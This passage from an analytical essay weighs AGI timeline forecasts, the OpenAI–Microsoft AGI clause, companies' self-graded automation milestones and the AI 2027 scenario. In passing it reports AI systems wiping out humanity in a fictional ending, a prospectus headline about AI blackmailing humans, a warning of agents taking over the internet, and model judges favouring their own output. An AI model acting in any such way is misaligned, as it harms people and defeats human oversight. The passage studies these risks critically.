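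Amodei also assessed his own record in 2026, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a decade-long trend, but almost any error in a two-year forecast would fall within it.

### Musk, Hassabis, Legg and Hinton

In 2024, Elon Musk said that if AGI meant "smarter than the smartest human", it was "probably next year, within two years", as NDTV quotes him. He had founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and it raised $6 billion in the spring of 2024. Both deadlines had passed by the spring of 2026. No agreed test exists for "smarter than the smartest human", but statements from Musk's competitors are good evidence that he was wrong, because they would have liked to announce the opposite. In May 2026, Hassabis still put AGI around 2030. Anthropic still found its researchers better than its models at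 choosing research directions. Musk had given new dates in January 2026, saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest.

Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that AGI was "maybe" five to ten years away, which meant 2030 to 2035. He gave the same five-to-ten-year range that December, in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, and guessed that AGI would take one or two more big breakthroughs. By May 2026 he expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible. He had moved to the near end of his April 2025 range, a smaller change than some headlines suggested. He attributed the change to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path.

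In the May interview, Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis also explained his remark at a Google conference the week before that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. He said he had picked his words to get governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency, and that some of his terms "were a little bit provocative". Several summaries wrongly presented this as a confession that AI leaders exaggerate their dates. Hassabis was talking about his own choice of words, and didn't say that he or anyone else had shaded a date. His explanation is still relevant to his forecasts, because a person who chooses vivid words to make governments act might also lean towards an early date for the same reason, though the motive he described was closer to campaigning than to fundraising.

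He made a shorter-range prediction in 2025 that may instead have been too conservative. When Perrigo asked how long it would be before an automated researcher could contribute meaningfully to AI research, Hassabis said "a few years". A year later, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% using about $18,000 of computing. Many people would call that a meaningful contribution, although humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

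In 2011, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023 he still stood by the 2028 estimate. Neither outcome can refute a single 50% forecast, so Legg won't have been proved wrong if 2028 ends without AGI. He already deserves some credit, because he made the forecast when language models could barely write a paragraph, and people who build the systems now argue about whether 2028 is a little early or a little late.

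Legg had also named a date in the 2020s on his blog before DeepMind existed, so his job can't have caused the belief. Something similar may be true of Amodei, who told a friend in 2007 that the singularity would arrive by 2040, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. Salary therefore can't be the source of either man's general outlook, but selection might be, since people who believed such things in 2007 were the most likely to found AI companies. Amodei's early prediction also doesn't support his present dates, which are more than a decade earlier than the one he gave as a student.

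Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists is the oldest one here that clearly failed. In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus quotes him as saying around 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus leaves out that Hinton also said it might take ten, but ten years have now passed too. Software can match radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, and Hinton has since said he meant only reading images. Radiologists also do other work, and their number has kept growing. His advice about training was wrong even if he meant only reading images, since some places are now short of radiologists.

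### Whether the errors follow the speaker's interest

| Prediction | Deadline | Speaker's stake then | Grade in December 2026 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011: 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | 2028 | Co-founder of DeepMind, then a start-up | Not due | Nobody yet |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Part-time job at Google | Too early | No single test; numbers of radiologists |
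| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human "within two years" | Spring 2026 | xAI was raising $6 billion | Too early | No agreed test; rivals' statements |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Anthropic had just raised $3.5 billion | Too early; about 50% at Anthropic that October | Redwood Research |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | The same | Not met, but too hedged to fail | Anthropic |
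| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | The same, plus its policy requests | Not quite due; probably too early | Anthropic |
| Hassabis, April 2025: AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Head of a laboratory that Google owns | Not due; he now says around 2030 | Nobody yet |
| Hassabis, April 2025: automated AI researcher "a few years away" | About 2028 | The same | Arguably too late | Anthropic |

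All three clear misses were too early, as you would expect if self-interest biased the forecasts of people who build AI. But if early and late errors were equally likely, all three would still be early one time in eight. Self-interest also explains Hinton's error poorly, because he had little to gain from what hospitals did about radiologists. He believed in a method he had spent his life developing, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take, even without a financial incentive.

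Checking AGI forecasts before AGI arrives also biases the record, because the only errors it can reveal are dates that were too early. A 2015 forecast of AGI in 2060 may be thirty years too late, but nobody can show that until AGI exists. Any list of failed AGI dates will therefore look like a list of optimists, whatever the forecasters' motives were. Predictions about smaller milestones don't have this problem, and the leaders' record on those is more mixed.

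Comparing speakers might be more informative than counting misses. Musk and Amodei, who had to raise money from outside investors, gave earlier dates than Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to a very profitable company. Hassabis himself told Perrigo that there had been "a lot of watering down" of the definition of AGI, and offered "raising money" as one possible reason. He was describing his competitors, so his claim should also be discounted for his own interest. His definition is also stricter than theirs, which would produce a later date even if all of them were equally honest.

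Eight predictions chosen because they were famous can't show how reliable AI executives' forecasts are. People are more likely to remember forecasts that were dramatic or badly wrong than dull ones that were correct. Three of the eight also come from one company in one week. A fair test would be to collect every dated prediction AI executives made in, say, 2024, decide without looking at the results what would count as each one coming true, and have people with no stake grade them.

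### Leaders who sound less hopeful, and sceptics with companies

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", and a year later said that progress was slower than he had hoped. The second remark seems to deserve more weight, since company leaders are normally expected to sound hopeful. However, Meta had been struggling to keep up with its rivals, which gave Zuckerberg a reason to describe the whole field as slow. Meta also relies on advertising revenue, so news of slow AI progress would worry its shareholders less than Anthropic's.

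Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He has argued for years that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, won't lead to human-level intelligence. He now runs AMI Labs, a start-up developing a different approach. His stake is as direct as Amodei's, because investors have little reason to fund AMI Labs unless they believe him about language models.

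At least one of LeCun's predictions has proved wrong. In January 2022 he said that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, models trained mostly on text were answering such questions correctly. His start-up didn't exist yet, and he worked for a company that was building language models. Like Hinton's, his error was in the direction of his scientific beliefs and had little to do with money.

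### Marcus's proposal and what insiders know

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, argued that the press should print a speaker's conflicts of interest and past predictions next to any new prediction, and should ask independent experts more often. He was responding to large promises that the head of Microsoft's AI division had made in the Financial Times. His reason was that executives lose nothing by making promises.

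For Amodei, such a note might read: "Mr Amodei's company is selling shares. In March 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of code within six months. A month after that deadline, the figure at his own company was about 50%." Those three lines would give readers most of what they need to decide how much to discount his next forecast.

Marcus would also need a note on his interests, since he founded an AI company, sold it to Uber, and now writes a newsletter for readers who expect him to be sceptical. His evidence can be one-sided. As proof that AI still makes things up, he cites a database of lawyers caught relying on invented material, which grew from 112 cases to 914 in less than a year. Presumably many more lawyers were using AI by the end of that period, so the count could have risen even if the models were improving.

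The usual argument for listening to insiders is that they have seen systems the public hasn't. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in early 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and that it would clearly come within a couple of years. According to R&D World, he also described a model, code-named Spud, as the product of perhaps two years of research. OpenAI had reportedly just finished the first stage of its training. Nobody outside the company could check his description, though he may well have had good reasons for his confidence.

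However, a laboratory's staff may use a model only weeks or months before the public does, so such knowledge should help them predict the next year much more than the next ten. Amodei's prediction about code should have suited an insider, since it looked six months ahead and concerned work at his own company, but it was wrong. Redwood's author, who had heard some of the same information from Anthropic staff but didn't run the company, came closer. Insiders can be wrong even about the present. The same author reports that an Anthropic employee told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code when it plainly didn't.

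Insiders are more convincing when they speak against their employer's interest. In the autumn of 2026, Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a personal forecast of "broadly superhuman AI" by roughly the end of 2027. In Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, he also says that AI companies should cut the pace of their research to about a quarter. Amodei had also called for a slower pace that September, but for a much smaller reduction. Lin's interview is hard to read as an advertisement, so it is good evidence that he means what he says. It is weaker evidence that he's right, since Anthropic tends to attract people who already expect AI to advance quickly.

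This reply doesn't defeat Marcus's proposal, because a newspaper can print an insider's forecast and the note about conflicts together. A harder problem is that checking predictions against outcomes puts people who make clear ones at a disadvantage. The Redwood post raises the concern that it would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promises to praise those who make them. Amodei has a missed deadline on his record because he named a number and a date, while an executive who says only that AGI is "thousands of days" away will never have one. An editor could deal with that by adding a line saying that such speakers have made no prediction anyone could check.

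## The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause and milestones that companies grade themselves

An executive who names an early date for AGI in an interview loses little if the date is wrong. But from 2019 to 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave AGI legal consequences. If OpenAI achieved it, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) used OpenAI's public announcements to trace how the terms changed.

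### Who gained from an early declaration

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board decided whether a system met that definition, and Microsoft had no vote in that decision.

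An early declaration would have let OpenAI sell its most valuable system itself or license it to one of Microsoft's competitors, while Microsoft gained from a late declaration or none. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and the data centres that ran its models. If its board had declared AGI on weak evidence, OpenAI would have risked losing both and would probably have faced a lawsuit. OpenAI therefore had more to gain from threatening to invoke the clause in negotiations than from invoking it.

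These interests affect how much weight to give the two chief executives' remarks about AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who in February 2025 called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to credit itself with an AGI milestone. He may have been right, but his company had the most to lose from such a claim. Sam Altman's remark that August that AGI was "not a super useful term" seems to go against OpenAI's interest, since AGI was its way out of the licence. But OpenAI was then negotiating with Microsoft over converting into a more conventional company, so Altman also had a reason to play down AGI.

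### From a profit test to an expert panel

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI, which The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The test mainly protected Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money, and it could no longer end Microsoft's rights by pointing to an impressive system unless that system could earn enough to pay Microsoft in full. OpenAI still had some room to argue for an early date, because the test counted what its systems could earn, even if they had not yet earned it.

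Profit is a poor definition of AGI. A popular chatbot could make $100 billion in profit over enough years without matching people at most work, and a real AGI might earn very little if several companies had one and competed on price. Profit makes more sense as a contract term, because the companies were dividing money and an accountant can measure profits more easily than anyone can measure general intelligence.

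In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire after 2030. OpenAI still gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, but the verdict mattered less than before because Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would share in OpenAI's gains.

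The companies didn't publish the panel's members or its criteria. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but the public couldn't read it. The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake would be making the decision. That is a fair objection to the secrecy, but the two companies wanted opposite verdicts, and Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties can bring out the truth in that situation. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's research and had engineers who could understand it, so it could have contested a weak claim. A panel that heard from both companies would probably have learned more than the European Commission did from three chief executives who all wanted people to believe in AGI. However, only OpenAI could start the process, so the panel would never have met if OpenAI had built AGI but preferred to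 keep Microsoft's support.

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. On these terms, neither company gains from declaring AGI early or late.

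OpenAI's agreement to this is at most weak evidence that its leaders didn't expect AGI before 2030. OpenAI did give up the chance to stop paying early, since an AGI verdict in 2028 would have ended its payments two years sooner. But in return it got the cap and the freedom to license its models elsewhere, and it avoided a likely legal fight over the meaning of AGI.

### OpenAI's research intern

Nobody with an opposing interest checks the milestones that OpenAI sets for itself. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman announced two of them in October 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI would have an AI that could help with research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 it would have a more capable automated researcher.

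On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. This is true, but OpenAI didn't invent the definition at the last minute. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had already described the intern in March as handling tasks that take a person a few days.

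A bigger problem is that the definition is very easy to meet. It sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. A system that finished one three-day task after a dozen corrections would arguably qualify, as would one that finished nine out of ten such tasks alone.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, their agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours each adds three agent-workdays to the total, even if she discards all their output.

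OpenAI also tried to measure success directly. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once. Those tasks would take a person about one working day, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days. OpenAI acknowledges that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

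The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 40 of those succeed. The reported success rate is then 80%, but if all the unclear tasks failed, the true rate is 40%. That is the worst case, but some upward bias seems likely, because code that works leaves a clear record when a researcher adds it to the shared codebase, while a researcher who gives up on a session may leave no record of why.

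OpenAI had a commercial reason to announce success, because it had confidentially submitted a draft share prospectus three months earlier, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. But it published the intervention figure itself and warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its measurements suggested. It also noted that its researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power. These admissions make the rest of the post more believable. At the same time, evidence of rapid progress helps the case made by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as a share sale, because he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

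The public deadline was still useful. Because Altman had named the month, people would have noticed if OpenAI had said nothing in September.

OpenAI hasn't set a test for whether it has met its 2028 goal. Altman and Pachocki said that they would "define what that means" when the time came, and would not try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. OpenAI has since described the automated researcher as working under human supervision to advance AI and make it safer. Since the intern also works under human direction, the two must differ in how much they can do alone, which OpenAI hasn't specified. When OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards this goal, outsiders can't tell how much is left.

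### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published a similar measure, its R&D Automation Index, in September 2026, using ratings made by its own models. By these ratings, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Researchers have found that language models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. If this bias stays constant, it distorts the level more than the trend, so the rise since February is better evidence than the 26% figure. But the trend could be misleading if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if its staff began describing their work differently.

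A share of this kind can rise even if Claude takes over none of the work that people used to do. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and Claude starts leading 35 small ones that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, although people still lead 100. Weighting the projects by importance would help, but someone would have to judge how important each one is.

It also matters whether "leading" a project includes choosing it. In Anthropic's tests that spring, Claude was still weak at deciding what to work on. The index is compatible with those results if people chose the projects that Claude "leads", but if Claude also chose them, it must have improved a lot in a few months.

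### What an outside check would need

A company that wanted outsiders to believe its grade would have to set the definition before the deadline. For the 2028 goal, OpenAI could announce that it will test agents on tasks that experienced researchers have estimated would take three to five days. Judges who don't know whether a person or an agent did the work would decide whether each result is acceptable. OpenAI would meet the goal if agents succeeded at 70% of the tasks with at most one human intervention per task. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but critics could argue about them before anyone knew whether OpenAI would pass.

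The auditor would also need the raw data, including abandoned and unclear sessions, and would have to draw the sample independently of the company. The audit need not be expensive, because a random sample of 100 tasks usually gives a success rate within ten percentage points of the true one, which is enough to distinguish 40% from 80%.

Finally, the auditor must be free to publish a negative result. AI companies have good reasons to protect the details of their research, but a confidentiality agreement can do that without letting the company block or delay the verdict. Financial auditors work roughly this way. Companies pay them and show them private records, but the auditors can still refuse to approve the accounts. Payment by the company remains a weakness, as it was when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts, so it would be better if someone else chose the auditor.

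OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. That would produce more figures, but companies would still be grading themselves unless the law also required an audit. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They could check its index if their agreement covers it and allows them to publish what they find.

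### Forecasts that carry legal liability

Anthropic made its share prospectus public on 26 October 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI's June submission was confidential, so readers can compare only Anthropic's prospectus with what its leaders say elsewhere.

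American law is stricter about a prospectus than about an interview. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbor" that protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. But the safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings, where investors have no earlier disclosures to help them judge the company's forecasts.

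Companies that are going public still have other defences. Courts may reject an investor's claim if specific warnings accompanied the forecast, and they usually treat vague optimism as sales talk. In the *Omnicare* case of 2015, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits facts that undermine its basis. The same reasoning would probably protect the forecast about cancer in Dario Amodei's video for investors, though less so if Anthropic had unpublished research that pointed the other way.

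Time limits protect him even more. Investors generally have to sue within three years of an offering, in this case by November 2029, and they can't recover losses while the shares are worth more than the $83 offer price. A forecast for the following year could therefore lead to a lawsuit, but one for the mid-2030s is practically out of reach of these rules. Anthropic's restrictions on selling shares also deter short-term exaggeration more than long-term exaggeration. The co-founders must wait up to a year to sell, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so a founder who exaggerates what AI will do in six months may be proved wrong before selling. That won't happen with a claim about 2035.

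Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks. SpaceX, which owns the rival company xAI, had used 38 pages in its own prospectus (People Matters, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that near-future models could substantially automate AI development (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that Anthropic might not have time to evaluate models that arrive so quickly.

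The website The State of AI argues that such warnings mean more in a prospectus than they did when Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence. This is only partly right, because a company can be held liable for leaving out a serious risk but rarely for including one that never happens. A cautious lawyer would list human extinction whether its probability was 20% or 1%. Anthropic also had a special reason to include it, because Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and investors could have quoted him in court if the prospectus had left that risk out. The warning therefore partly repeats what he had already said, and isn't independent evidence for it.

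The prospectus is also vaguer than Anthropic's leader and staff have been. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10%. The prospectus's "could" and "near-future" commit the company to no probability or date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound like a normal company. If its leaders' warnings were mainly advertising, they should be strongest in the document that sells the shares. That they are milder there is some evidence that they are sincere, although lawyers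 may have removed anything specific enough to sue over.

Anthropic's spending commitments may be better evidence of its expectations than the risk factors are. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its leaders must expect revenue to grow enormously, though not necessarily because of AGI. The business plan is more directly relevant to AGI. According to Mowshowitz, its core is having AI build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

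On the day the shares began trading, after the offering had closed to buyers at $83, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure. But the prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying at the frontier, and on Mowshowitz's reading Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes, so impatient shareholders can't outvote them, which makes the promise somewhat more credible. However, investors would find it hard to sue over the promise because Anthropic decides how long is necessary.

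## AI 2027, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Company leaders can profit from predicting that AGI will come soon, so a reader might prefer forecasts from people who don't sell AI. Small nonprofits write scenarios, academics survey AI researchers, and tournaments score people on how well they predict. Their forecasts still differ widely, with central dates for AGI or something close to it ranging from the late 2020s to the twenty-second century.

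### How AI 2027 got its date

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that is very good at programming and uses it to speed up its AI research. During 2027 its systems take over the company's coding and then become superintelligent. In one of the two endings, the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

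In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, published a forecast of the years up to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed, though his praise isn't independent because he helped write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and broke with the company in mid-2024, so he had no employer to please when he wrote the scenario, although people who leave a start-up can still own shares in it.

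Kokotajlo's old forecasts are more useful than his employment history for judging whether his job at OpenAI created his beliefs. He expected AGI around 2029 before he joined and moved to 2027 afterward, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). What he saw at OpenAI or the people around him could explain the two-year shift, but the job can't explain why he expected AGI around 2029 before he started.

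*AI 2027* follows what its authors thought most likely to happen at each stage, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). They also built a model to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers. One version extended the trend in the length of programming task that AI can complete, which the research organisation METR measures. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on a test of research engineering, then added time for the differences between the test and real work. Each version ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median dates for a "superhuman coder" were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model had mistakes or left something out.

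At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The year in the title was the most likely single year, which can be much earlier than the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is only 45%, so the median is after 2029. Several newspapers mistakenly compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported a longer delay than the authors had announced. That mistake is easy to make when the title gives only one year.

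Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Neither is evidence that the scenario changed a policy.

### The curve that reached infinity

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a long examination of the model. The main target was its assumption that progress might speed up in a particular way, with each doubling of task length taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, the third about four, and so on. The total is

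5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months

In this model, AI can complete tasks of any length after 50 months, regardless of where it starts. An AI that could only do one-second tasks would get there at the same time as one that could already do an hour's work, because both have infinitely many doublings to go and those doublings take the same total time. A model like this gives an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today.

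The authors made this assumption because an AI that can do everything a person can do has no upper limit on the length of tasks it can complete, so the curve has to steepen at some point if AGI is possible. But this doesn't establish when the steepening starts or how sharp it is, and the forecast depends heavily on both. The authors conceded several smaller points. They apologised for sharing a graph that didn't represent the model's typical output, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and agreed that their research-engineering test perhaps didn't belong in the model. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

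By August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself listed disagreement over this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from task length. Titotal could find the problems because the project had published its model in detail, which no AI company has done for the date its chief executive has forecast.

### Later, then earlier

The forecast dates for AGI moved both earlier and later after publication. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

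| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons why their April 2026 forecasts were earlier than their previous ones. AI had improved quickly at METR's programming tasks, and Anthropic's coding tool had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers inside AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. They argued that if nobody at those companies expected this by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must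 be some evidence for it. This is correct as a matter of probability, but it means that their forecast isn't fully independent of the companies.

In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and added two ways of predicting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to working twenty times as fast. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

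The forecast date is sensitive to the starting estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers. A METR study found that programmers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. If the true figure is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the extra speed has to grow from 0.04 to 19. At the same doubling time, that takes about 44 months and moves the date to spring 2030.

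Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date. I think this agreement deserves less weight than he gives it. The same three people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple speed-up model before he set his values for it. Two of the methods also draw on evidence from Anthropic, with its revenue central to one and surveys of its staff important to the other.

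The August forecasts are also now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This makes them more useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but harder to score if a slowdown happens.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contained many dated predictions that could be compared with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimated that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%.

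The 65% average includes a much worse result on the prediction that matters most to the scenario. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up software research only 17% as much as they had predicted for that point. The average came mostly from measures such as test scores and data centre construction. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent by accelerating its own development, so revenue can't make up for a shortfall in that acceleration.

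By August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had removed their older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the improvement. They also admitted that the scenario's account of mid-2026 was "more of a miss". China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the survey they used to measure public concern about AI showed no increase.

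At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This calculation assumes that everything moves at the same percentage of the predicted pace, which is doubtful given the gap between revenue and research speed-up. But it still lets outsiders check the forecast each year. Most famous people in AI never allow this kind of check, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks such dates, because they rarely make specific predictions and hardly ever update them.

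### Interests other than money

The AI Futures Project has an interest in its forecasts even if it sells nothing. In the summer of 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its plan for managing the arrival of advanced AI, along with proposals for regulating American AI companies. Lawmakers are more likely to adopt such proposals if they think AGI is close. Its forecasters' reputations are also tied to *AI 2027*, and they grade the scenario themselves, much as OpenAI graded its research intern.

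Their behaviour in 2025 is some evidence against this bias. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his median forecast back by more than two years, and he said so publicly while newspapers reported that he had postponed the apocalypse. An advocate who cared only about raising the alarm would have kept quiet. Announcing the change was as much against his interest as it is against an executive's to admit that AGI isn't near.

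Selection is probably the more serious problem. In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060, and he deliberately leaned towards later dates because he thought people in AI safety were selected for believing in early ones. By mid-2024 his median was 2035. He no longer remembers all the reasons, but thinks one was that he had spent "a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people may have shown him good arguments, but he was also moving towards the view of a community he had already identified as biased.

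Funders may also favour researchers who think that AGI is near. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, might do so, given its heavy spending on reducing the risks of AI. It has supported both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which run the surveys discussed below. Both organisations have reported median dates around the middle of the century, so its funding evidently didn't lead to early forecasts.

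### Free publicity for the companies

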